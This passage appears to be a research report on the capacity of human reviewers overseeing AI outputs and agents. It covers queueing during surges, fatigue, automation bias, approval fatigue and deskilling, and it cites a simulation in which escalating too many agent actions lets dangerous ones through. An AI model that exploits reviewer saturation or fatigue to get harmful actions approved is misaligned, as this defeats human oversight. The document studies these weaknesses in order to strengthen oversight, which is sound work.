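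Small changes in pace also have a large effect on recovery time. If reviewers spend 13 minutes on each case during the recovery instead of their previous 12, their spare capacity falls from 10 cases an hour to a little over 5, and clearing 420 cases takes 78 hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains that an extra minute of checking delays every task waiting behind it, so the total delay it causes grows with the queue. This gives reviewers a reason to check fewer outputs, which may be efficient but puts accuracy at risk.

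Review times can also vary widely while their average stays the same. For small teams with high utilisation, Gans and colleagues approximate the effect by multiplying the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. Suppose 95% of cases take 8 minutes and 5% take 88. The average is still 12 minutes, but the mean wait in an ordinary hour rises from 2.7 minutes to about 4.2. This variation matters on a normal day, but in a surge it matters much less than a change in the average.

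If cases have deadlines, a backlog can become intolerable long before it stops growing. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the Erlang C queueing formula to estimate how long their escalations will wait for review. It treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse the action. It requires the system to refuse the action if no reviewer can reach the case in time.

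Suppose reviewers in the invented service must start each case within four hours. They can meet that deadline only while the backlog is no longer than 240 cases, and the three-hour surge pushes it past that after about an hour and 43 minutes. If the service accepts every case and reviews them in order of arrival, about 1,160 cases miss the deadline, 900 of which arrive after the surge is over. If it refuses new cases whenever the backlog is at 240, it turns away about 180 and reviews all the others on time. Whether those refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm they do, which may be little if an AI agent is refused permission to delete a file but could be a lot if a valid insurance claim is refused.

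Cases may also leave the queue before anyone reviews them, as when a claimant withdraws or a post becomes too old to matter. In call centres, this happens when callers hang up, and Gans and colleagues recommend replacing Erlang C with Erlang A, which allows for it. In one busy half-hour, a centre with 223 agents coped because a small share of callers gave up. A model without hang-ups would have shown the centre as overloaded, and even with two more agents it would have predicted waits of almost seven minutes, roughly ten times too long.

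A manager who tracks only the length of a review queue can mistake lapsed cases for a quick recovery. If 5% of waiting cases lapse every hour, the surge backlog peaks at 390 and clears in about 22 hours instead of 42. But by then about 200 cases have lapsed without review, likely including the urgent ones.

Repeat submissions have the opposite effect. If people who hear nothing submit five duplicate cases an hour, spare capacity falls by half and recovery takes 84 hours. With ten duplicates an hour, the backlog never clears, even though the model is working again. Some duplicates may be easy to recognise, so a service that merges them before they reach a reviewer could keep most of its spare capacity. Genuine repeats, such as appeals, are harder to avoid. *Staffing many-server systems with admission control and retrials* (Janssen and van Leeuwaarden, 2013) refines the square-root rule for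 systems where some of the requests turned away come back. This matters for the refusal policy above, because the 180 people it turned away may try again.

### How soon extra reviewers can start

In the invented service, 21 reviewers could clear the backlog within eight hours of the end of the surge, which is nine more than the current shift has. The fastest way to add them is to use staff who already know the work and are in the building doing something else. Gans and colleagues describe a hypothetical call centre that has 200 agents but only 100 on the phones at a time, because each spends half the day on breaks and other duties. A review team with a similar arrangement could add people within minutes by postponing training and meetings. Cross-trained staff from other departments could join just as quickly if they have practised recently and already have access to the review system. The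 current shift can also stay late. If all twelve reviewers work two extra hours alongside the next shift, they clear another 120 cases, though tired people may make more mistakes.

On-call staff take longer to arrive. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated a surge in an intensive care unit where additional nurses arrived two hours after the decision to call them. Over the 24 hours shown, calling nurses only once there was a shortage left the unit short by 35 nurse-hours, while calling them based on predicted risk still left it short by 24.

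Suppose the invented service calls in nine reviewers as soon as the surge begins. With the same two-hour delay, they arrive with an hour of the surge left, and the team clears the backlog just under seven hours after the surge ends. If the manager waits until the surge is over to call them, the team needs more than nine hours. Calling early helps, but the people already on duty still have to handle the first two hours of any surge alone, and in an outage 1,880 cases build up in that time.

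Two hours may also be optimistic. *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* warns that even six hours' notice may be too little to bring in clinical staff, particularly at night or on weekends.

Extra staff can be hard to find even with a day's notice. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital trial of a two-stage system that lasted over four months. Managers set the basic rota four to six weeks ahead, then used a new forecast the day before each shift to decide how many surge nurses to call in at higher pay. Nursing leaders reported that they could not find enough nurses for 40.6% of day shifts and followed the recommendation for only 17.4%. On average, the department was 3.5 nurses short of the recommended number. Each missing nurse was associated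 with about two minutes of extra waiting per patient.

The system still seems to have been useful. Staffing cost about $162 an hour less than before, after adjusting for patient numbers and other factors, while the average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes. But the trial compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the saving.

In the theory behind the trial, surge staff are a routine tool. Hu, Chan and Dong find that surge staffing reduces costs most when uncertainty about the arrival rate is larger than ordinary random variation. In their model, if a surge nurse costs twice as much as a regular one, the cheapest plan calls in at least one on about half of all shifts. They also consider paying a small retainer to a fixed pool of on-call nurses, which would probably suit a review team better than searching for volunteers during an outage.

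But their main model assumes that managers know the arrival rate before the shift starts. So does Yang and Shen's, which uses simulation to prepare a lookup table of how many surge staff to call. A hospital can get some warning of a busy day from a weather forecast, but a review team has no comparable warning that its model provider will release a faulty update tomorrow morning. Forecast-based staffing could help with predictable outside events, such as an election or a product launch, but the retainer and the lookup table are more useful for sudden failures.

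Contractors who are already working for other clients can respond faster than on-call staff. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) combines square-root staffing for the in-house team with a threshold for sending overflow to an outside company in real time. This performed well in numerical tests across a wide range of conditions. A review team would need to sign the contract, grant data access and train the contractor's staff beforehand. It should also ask who the contractor's other clients are, because if several use the same AI provider, an outage could make them all need the contractor at once.

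Hiring is too slow to help with a surge already under way. Gans and colleagues report that recruitment and training take two or three months in many call centres, sometimes much longer, and that many centres lose more than half their staff each year. A team that wants 14 reviewers on duty next spring therefore has to start recruiting in the winter and allow for anyone who leaves in the meantime.

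## How reviewers' accuracy changes as the load rises

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer finishes five cases an hour with the same accuracy, however many cases are waiting. In practice, people tend to speed up when work piles up, then slow down if the pressure lasts. The effect on their accuracy is less clear. Much of the field evidence comes from hospitals, which record when staff act and often learn later whether a decision was right.

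### Short bursts and sustained overload

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied patient transport and surgical care at a US teaching hospital. They timed about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients around the building and followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients from admission to discharge. In both cases they separated current load from overwork, meaning how far the load had exceeded its usual level over the preceding hours or days.

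When the porters' load rose by 20%, their trips became about 3% faster. But if the share of busy porters had been ten percentage points above normal for the previous four hours, trips became 0.9% slower.

In the invented service, a surge raises utilisation from 83% to 100%, also a 20% increase. If reviewers responded as the porters did, they would save about 22 seconds a case and finish almost 62 cases an hour. This would make little difference while 200 an hour are arriving, but spare capacity is small during the recovery, so keeping up the faster pace would shorten the recovery from 42 hours to about 35. Reviewers probably wouldn't keep it up, since four hours of overwork would cancel about half the gain.

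The surgery unit showed the same pattern on a larger scale. A 10% higher load shortened stays by about 20%, while a week at one percentage point above the usual load lengthened them by 2%. Sustained overload also appeared to raise a patient's risk of dying in hospital, from 6.8% to about 9% when the load over the previous week had been ten percentage points above normal. This estimate is imprecise, and the increase in the odds of death could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 90%. Current load had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital.

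Some of the unit's extra speed came from sending patients home early. Kc and Terwiesch linked this to an increase in deaths after discharge of fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Reviewers can take a similar shortcut by closing a case after fewer checks.

Speeding up also has a limit. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of several hospitals, found that patients' stays first lengthen as beds fill, then shorten as staff hurry, then lengthen again once staff can no longer compensate. A manager who has seen only the middle stage could easily expect too much from the team in a serious surge.

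Work can slow under a heavier load without getting worse. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a study of hospital doctors in which heavier workloads were associated with longer stays and higher costs, but not with more deaths or readmissions. Perhaps those doctors kept to their usual standards and took longer. Reviewers who did the same would stay accurate, but their backlog would grow.

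### Errors on busy radiology shifts

Radiologists' work is closer to case review, since they examine one case after another and decide whether something is wrong. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) studied specialists who read brain and spine scans at a large US medical centre. They found 643 errors, according to Radiology Business. Radiologists who read 26 or fewer examinations in a shift made 1.59 errors per 1,000, while those who read more made 2.58. The second rate is 62% higher, but the difference is only about one recorded error per 1,000 examinations.

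Error rates per examination are more informative than comparisons between whole shifts. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports on another study by Ivanovic's group, in which radiologists read an average of 34 examinations on error-free shifts and 47 on shifts with errors. Some of that gap would appear even if accuracy never changed, because radiologists who read more examinations have more chances to make a mistake.

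The effect of volume is also hard to separate from that of other conditions. A study summarised by Imaging Technology News (2023) found higher odds of an error on busier shifts and on weekends, but the link with volume appeared only on weekdays. Errors were also more common in scans that took longer to read, probably because those scans were harder, so a long review time is weak evidence that a reviewer was careful.

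Hours already worked may be a better warning sign of errors than the time of day. The review article *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. It also cites evidence of slightly more major discrepancies overnight than by day. But in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), a study of 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists, senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

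None of these studies shows how much accuracy a reviewer loses by hurrying. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. If that held for the invented service, a reviewer who normally misses 8% of the model's errors would miss 10%, but the team would finish 120 cases an hour, and the backlog from the three-hour surge would clear in about three and a half hours instead of 42. Many services would accept that trade, but the estimate concerns medical images, which a radiologist can take in partly at a glance. A claims reviewer who halves the time on a case may never open the relevant document.

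### A million mammograms without a decline

Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of watching. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since reproduced it in many laboratory experiments. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for it in routine English breast screening, using 360 experts' decisions on mammograms from 1,069,566 women.

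Experts who read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more detected cancer at the same rate throughout. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Easier cases at the end of a session don't seem to explain these changes. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went.

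This is the strongest evidence against assuming that accuracy falls after a fixed number of cases. But the experts in the study set their own pace and breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired. A reviewer with 420 cases waiting may not feel free to do that.

The lower recall rate may also be less reassuring in a review queue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became no better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue, but needed stronger evidence before recalling someone. In signal detection theory, which analyses yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, this is a change in the decision threshold. How much harm the change does depends on how common the problem is.

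Suppose a reviewer initially flags 84% of bad cases and 16% of good ones. With the same ability but more reluctance to flag anything, the rates might become 69% and 7%. Here is what that does to 1,000 cases:

| Bad cases among 1,000 | Extra bad cases missed | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 91 |
| 300 | 45 | 64 |

The first row is close to breast screening, where about 1% of the women had cancer. The second is more like a review queue, because the service escalates cases that the model is likely to have got wrong. A reviewer who becomes more inclined to accept the model's answers would do much more damage in the queue.

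The loss of accuracy seems to vary even among screening programmes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which radiologists' false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the cancers they detected also fell by 5%.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers become less reliable with each case, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for an AI coding agent, a program that carries out actions such as installing software or deleting files. In the simulation, a scoring system rates the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, and a reviewer sees those that reach the escalation threshold.

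The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C cases. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each case until it reaches a floor of 0.2. After ℓ cases it is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

With C at 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th case and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan ran 125 actions through the simulation at different thresholds:

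| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at the best rate | Danger that gets through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Below the best escalation rate, too many dangerous actions run unreviewed. Above it, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before later dangerous ones arrive. Suppose an extra action has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the reviewer is 80% reliable. Escalating it catches 0.08 dangerous actions on average. But if it also lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points on each later case, and four of those cases are dangerous, the reviewer misses an additional 0.08 dangerous actions on average, which cancels the gain.

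The order of the cases therefore matters. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, the extra low-risk ones would come last and could not affect the others, so full escalation would be the safest policy even in this model. An agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, which makes sorting difficult, but a service with a backlog can sort its queue.

Turan's curve also shows what might happen in the invented service, if C is 25 and the model's errors are spread evenly over a shift:

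| Shift | Cases per reviewer | Model errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary hours | 33 | 2% |
| Eight hours in a surge | 40 | 6% |
| Twelve hours in a surge | 60 | 21% |
| Eight hours at double speed | 80 | 36% |

A surge by itself adds only seven cases to each reviewer's shift, because most of the extra work waits in the queue. The large losses in accuracy come from overtime and rushing, the usual ways to shorten that queue. These percentages are only illustrative, because the curve counts cases but ignores how long each one takes, and 25 twelve-minute reviews may be much more tiring than 25 quick approvals.

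### What the simulation can establish

Turan's simulation shows that extra review can reduce safety if attention declines steeply enough. It provides no evidence that people's attention does decline that way, because Turan assumed the curve and says the result follows from it.

The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found that consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the 993 scan reports that trainees wrote over 21 overnight shifts. The disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment in 5.6% of cases.

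Which actions count as "dangerous" is also uncertain. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, then had language models relabel them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The simulated reviewers agreed moderately with each other (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions. This suggests that the labels depend on the reviewer's tolerance for risk, but simulated reviewers can't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

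The 64% escalation rate isn't a useful target either, because Turan chose mostly hard cases. About two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. A much larger share of a real agent's actions would probably be harmless.

### Deferring less to tired reviewers

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system designed to account for fatigue when deciding who handles each case. It assigns the decision to the model or the person based on the case and how many cases the person has already handled. It learns to do this by trial and error in simulated sessions, within limits on the share of cases that people receive.

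FALCON's simulated people improve during a short warm-up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. If ρ is the number of cases a person has handled, accuracy during the decline is

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-m)}}$$

where k sets the steepness and m is the case at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its lowest level. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy is about 96% at the 20th case and 73% at the 60th.

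The researchers compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue, using four sets of images. FALCON had the highest accuracy on every set, averaged over different divisions of work between model and person. They also tested it on one of those sets with fatigue patterns it had not specifically trained on. It beat the best alternative by about 2.5 percentage points when people stayed accurate and by more than 4 when they tired. Keeping count of each reviewer's cases could therefore be useful, but less so for reviewers whose accuracy holds steady.

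These people were also simulated. Zhang and colleagues' only comparison with human data was with a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. That is a loss of 0.12 percentage points per case, while Turan's reviewer loses 2 points, about 17 times as much. At the slower rate, escalating an action with a 10% chance of being dangerous would do net harm only if about 67 or more dangerous actions followed it. If reviewers tire that slowly, fatigue alone will rarely justify reviewing less. The much larger English study found no loss, so even the slower decline may be too pessimistic when people control their own breaks.

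### What people do when they approve agents' actions

AI agents create a new kind of review work because many of them ask for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who receive repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They quote developers who call the process "stultifying" and complain of having to "babysit the outputs". They also cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

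Those shortcuts are often reasonable, and the accounts don't show how many harmful actions they let through. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who approve agents' actions. A high approval rate would not show whether reviewers are reading carefully. If 98% of an agent's actions are harmless, a careful reviewer and one who has nearly stopped reading will both approve about 98% of them.

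These users' experience may not apply to a dedicated review team. A developer sees each prompt as an interruption to their own work and wants the agent to continue. A claims reviewer, whose whole job is to check claims, usually gains nothing from approving one. But a manager who rewards speed during a surge could give reviewers much the same incentive as the developers.

### Is more review always safer?

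More human review helps as long as reviewers have time to spare and the extra cases don't make them less accurate on the others. Even a tired reviewer might catch a mistake that nobody would catch if the model decided alone.

The assumption about time fails first. Once all twelve reviewers are busy, each extra case delays another, however alert they are. One failure that Reid and colleagues list for systems with several AI agents is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. The argument for limiting escalation therefore doesn't depend on Turan's curve. Fatigue would strengthen the argument, but the evidence on fatigue is mixed.

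Supporters of more review can reply that rest, rotation and better displays would raise the limit. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures, including training people to recognise their own fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions.

Giving each reviewer ten minutes off every hour cuts the team's capacity from 60 cases an hour to 50, if the rate of five cases an hour per reviewer doesn't already allow for breaks. Ordinary arrivals are also 50 an hour, so a backlog would never clear. Keeping the original capacity would take 15 reviewers. Rotation also requires extra people, unless reviewers who leave the queue swap with colleagues who already know the work.

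Fixed breaks may not be the best use of that time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that compared baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time with screeners who worked for up to an hour and took breaks when they chose. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. In the mammography data, experts were slower and more inclined to recall women after a break, but no better at finding cancer. A review team could reasonably let people choose their breaks, provided managers don't discourage them from stopping when the queue is long.

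Better displays look more promising because they can raise capacity without adding staff. If a clearer layout cut the average review from 12 minutes to 10, the team could finish 72 cases an hour, and recovery from the three-hour surge would take about 17 hours instead of 42. The team would still fall far behind while 200 cases an hour were arriving. Putting the model's answer at the top is an easy way to save time, but people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

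## Reviewing when the model's output is wrong or missing

A reviewer who starts from the model's answer relies on it being right most of the time. When the model fails, it may produce a wrong answer, a misleading risk score or summary, or no output at all. Researchers have tested wrong answers in experiments and studied missing ones in hospitals and a customer support company. There is much less evidence on misleading scores and summaries, although reviewers may find these the hardest to notice.

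### Wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each came with a suggested rating that was presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, and they made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated readings like these as signals that still need confirmation.

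People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know the physicians' groups gave the first group an average of about 85% and the second about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group scored roughly 23 percentage points lower on those cases.

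Both experiments compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so neither shows how people would have done with no suggestion. Part of the gap in performance comes from the help that a right suggestion gives, so the harm from a wrong one is smaller than the whole gap, by an unknown amount.

People can also underuse good suggestions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored far higher than either group. Overriding a right answer is as much a mistake as accepting a wrong one, and a policy on showing suggestions has to allow for both.

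### When to hide the model's answer

Whether to show suggestions depends on how often the model is right about the cases that reach reviewers. Let u be the share of cases that reviewers decide correctly without a suggestion, r the share they decide correctly when the suggestion is right, and w the share when it is wrong. If the model is right on a share p of the escalated cases, showing its answers improves accuracy only when

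$$p>\frac{u-w}{r-w}$$

Suppose reviewers in the invented service are right 80% of the time on their own, 95% with a right suggestion and 50% with a wrong one. Showing them the model's answers then improves their accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 67% of escalated cases. If the model is right on 70%, reviewers' accuracy rises from 80% to 81.5%. If the model is right on only 40%, reviewers' accuracy falls to 68%, and the team makes six more wrong decisions an hour than it would without the model's answers.

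Reviewers who defer more to the model need it to be more accurate before its answers help them. If they are right on only 20% of cases where the model's suggestion is wrong, as the inexperienced radiologists were, the model has to be right 80% of the time.

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its suggestions help reviewers, because the service escalates the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the model makes about 10 errors an hour among the 950 cases it decides alone and 17 or 18 among the 50 the service escalates. It is right on 97% of all cases but only about 65% of those in the review queue. That is just below the break-even point, so reviewers would do slightly better without the suggestions even on a normal day.

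Reviews can take longer when the model's suggestion is hidden, though. If a review takes 24 minutes without the suggestion and 12 with it, the twelve reviewers can do at most 10 of their 50 cases an hour without suggestions, which would use all their spare capacity. A service that can't hide every suggestion could hide them only for types of case where the model has been unreliable, or for irreversible decisions.

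Almost all of the answers in the audit sample are right, so reviewers have little reason to look hard at any one of them. In research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant costs an organisation more as its AI makes fewer errors. If 5% of the sampled answers are wrong and reviewers who can see the model's answers catch only half of the errors, the organisation will believe the model's error rate is 2.5%. Reviewers who decide without seeing the model's answer avoid that bias, but their own mistakes will also appear as disagreements with the model. A second person should therefore settle each disagreement before anyone counts it as a model error.

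A compromise is to reveal the model's answer only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, then let them change it. Sánchez describes a similar pattern, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the system and treat its output as one piece of evidence. That framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it against patient outcomes. Revealing the answer late saves less time than showing it at the start, because the reviewer has already done the work. But it keeps a record of what people decide unaided, which gives the organisation the value of u it needs for the calculation above.

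Once engineers suspect that the model's answers have got worse, it is usually sensible to hide them from reviewers on every case in the queue, if the reviewers can manage without them. Hiding the answers does not help catch confident errors that never reach the queue.

### Misleading scores and summaries

A reviewer can sometimes see that an answer contradicts the documents in front of them. A wrong risk score is much harder to spot, because its accuracy can only be judged over many cases. Sánchez cites a model that hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that its area under the curve was only 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to Sánchez, clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction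 at the bedside, but routine use did not reveal that this model's scores had drifted.

Suppose that in the invented service a score of 0.3 normally means that 30% of the answers are wrong, but after a faulty update it means 50%. In two hours, a reviewer sees ten of these cases and finds five errors instead of the usual three. Even if the model were working normally, a reviewer would find five or more errors about 15% of the time, so this reviewer has no strong reason to report a problem. The whole team sees 120 cases in the same period and finds about 60 errors instead of 36, which is very unlikely to be chance. Somebody therefore has to pool the reviewers' verdicts, and until they do, reviewers may give low-scoring cases less attention than they now need.

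A missing warning can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Levartovsky and Kopylov discuss AI in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, in a letter in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI marked possible growths, and suggest that doctors start looking for the marks instead of the growths. A claims reviewer whose software highlights suspicious invoice lines might similarly skim the rest of the invoice.

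Summaries raise the same difficulty, since a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out. The best field evidence is fairly reassuring about doctors who have other sources of information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a pre-consultation chatbot, compared the notes specialists wrote with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But those doctors met the patients and could ask questions. The trial also didn't test faulty summaries, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught an omission.

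### Does working with AI make people worse without it?

When the model returns nothing, reviewers can't be misled by its suggestion, but they may have lost some of the skill they need to work without the model.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95%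 confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The patients in the second period included more men, in whom adenomas are more common, so detection should if anything have risen. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking.

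Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the 28.4% from before clinics introduced the software, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A loss of unaided skill can't easily explain a lower rate with AI, but a change in patients or pace could. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as they would if some of those rates had been high by chance. In reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

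Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
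| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse once the AI was gone. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and detection in the other rooms did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

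The colonoscopy studies don't establish that AI erodes skill. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but the 6-point loss is too uncertain to base a staffing plan on.

### Customer support agents during outages

The closest parallel to a review team that suddenly loses its model comes from a customer support company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a tool that suggests replies to the company's agents during customer chats. The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers used these outages to test whether agents had learned anything from the tool or only followed its suggestions.

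During an outage, agents who had used the tool for about three months finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. Those with only a month of use were not much faster. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, while those who often ignored them showed no improvement in outages. This fits with agents learning from the tool, because an agent who tries a suggested reply sees how the customer responds.

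These estimates are noisy. Taken literally, chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the tool was introduced, but only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. It is more likely that the chats during outages were different than that agents worked faster because the tool had failed. The researchers also had no data on whether agents solved the customer's problem in the chats during outages, so agents could have gained some of the speed by doing worse work.

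The difference in tasks may explain part of the contrast with the Polish clinics. A support agent reads a suggested solution and can use it again from memory. A box around a growth shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor may learn little from it about how to search the next patient's bowel. van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors with reliable AI spend less effort on constant watching and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface. That can be a sensible use of attention, but only while the AI is on.

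The participants also differed in experience. The tool helped new and less skilled agents most and did little for the best ones, whereas the Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and so had less to learn. The studies also measured different things, and speed and accuracy can change separately. An agent can become faster but less accurate, and a doctor can miss more without spending less time. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and the Norwegian and Japanese findings suggest that the effect depends on circumstances even within colonoscopy.

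Reviewers probably learn something they can use in an outage if they read the model's reasons and check them against the rules, but they may not if they only look where the software has drawn a box.

### How long a review takes without the model

Even reviewers who have lost no skill may work more slowly without the model, because it often does part of their job before they open the case. It may have extracted dates and amounts from a scanned form, translated a letter, or found the policy clause that applies. If managers measure review times while the model is doing this work, they will overestimate how many cases reviewers can handle when it fails.

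The size of the effect varies greatly between tasks. In the 2024 trial with written cases, physicians took 519 seconds per case with the language model and 565 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Support agents handled about 15% more chats an hour with the tool. In a large Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, so losing it would mean 79% more reading for the same number of women. Colonoscopy inspections, by contrast, take longer with AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* puts the extra time at 0.15 to 0.57 minutes, presumably because doctors stop to look at what the AI marks.

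If the same changes applied to the invented service, its capacity of 60 cases an hour would become:

| Task | Capacity without the model |
|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | A little over 60 |
| Diagnosing written cases | 55 |
| Customer support chats | 52 |
| Breast screening | 33 |

Ordinary arrivals are 50 an hour, so the team would fall behind on a normal day at the breast screening figure. The support figure may be too pessimistic, since agents seem to keep some of their speed in an outage. But none of these comparisons includes the confusion of a sudden failure, when reviewers have to find the original documents and perhaps log in to systems they rarely use.

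Suppose each review takes 24 minutes without the model's help, instead of 12. Each reviewer then finishes 2.5 cases an hour, and the team's capacity falls from 60 cases an hour to 30. The queue still receives 50 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. This could happen without a surge, for example if the model still scores and escalates cases normally but the component that prepares summaries has failed. The service would need 20 reviewers just to match arrivals and 24 to return to 83% utilisation.

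A 20% increase in average review time, to 14.4 minutes, leaves the team no margin because its capacity then only equals ordinary arrivals.

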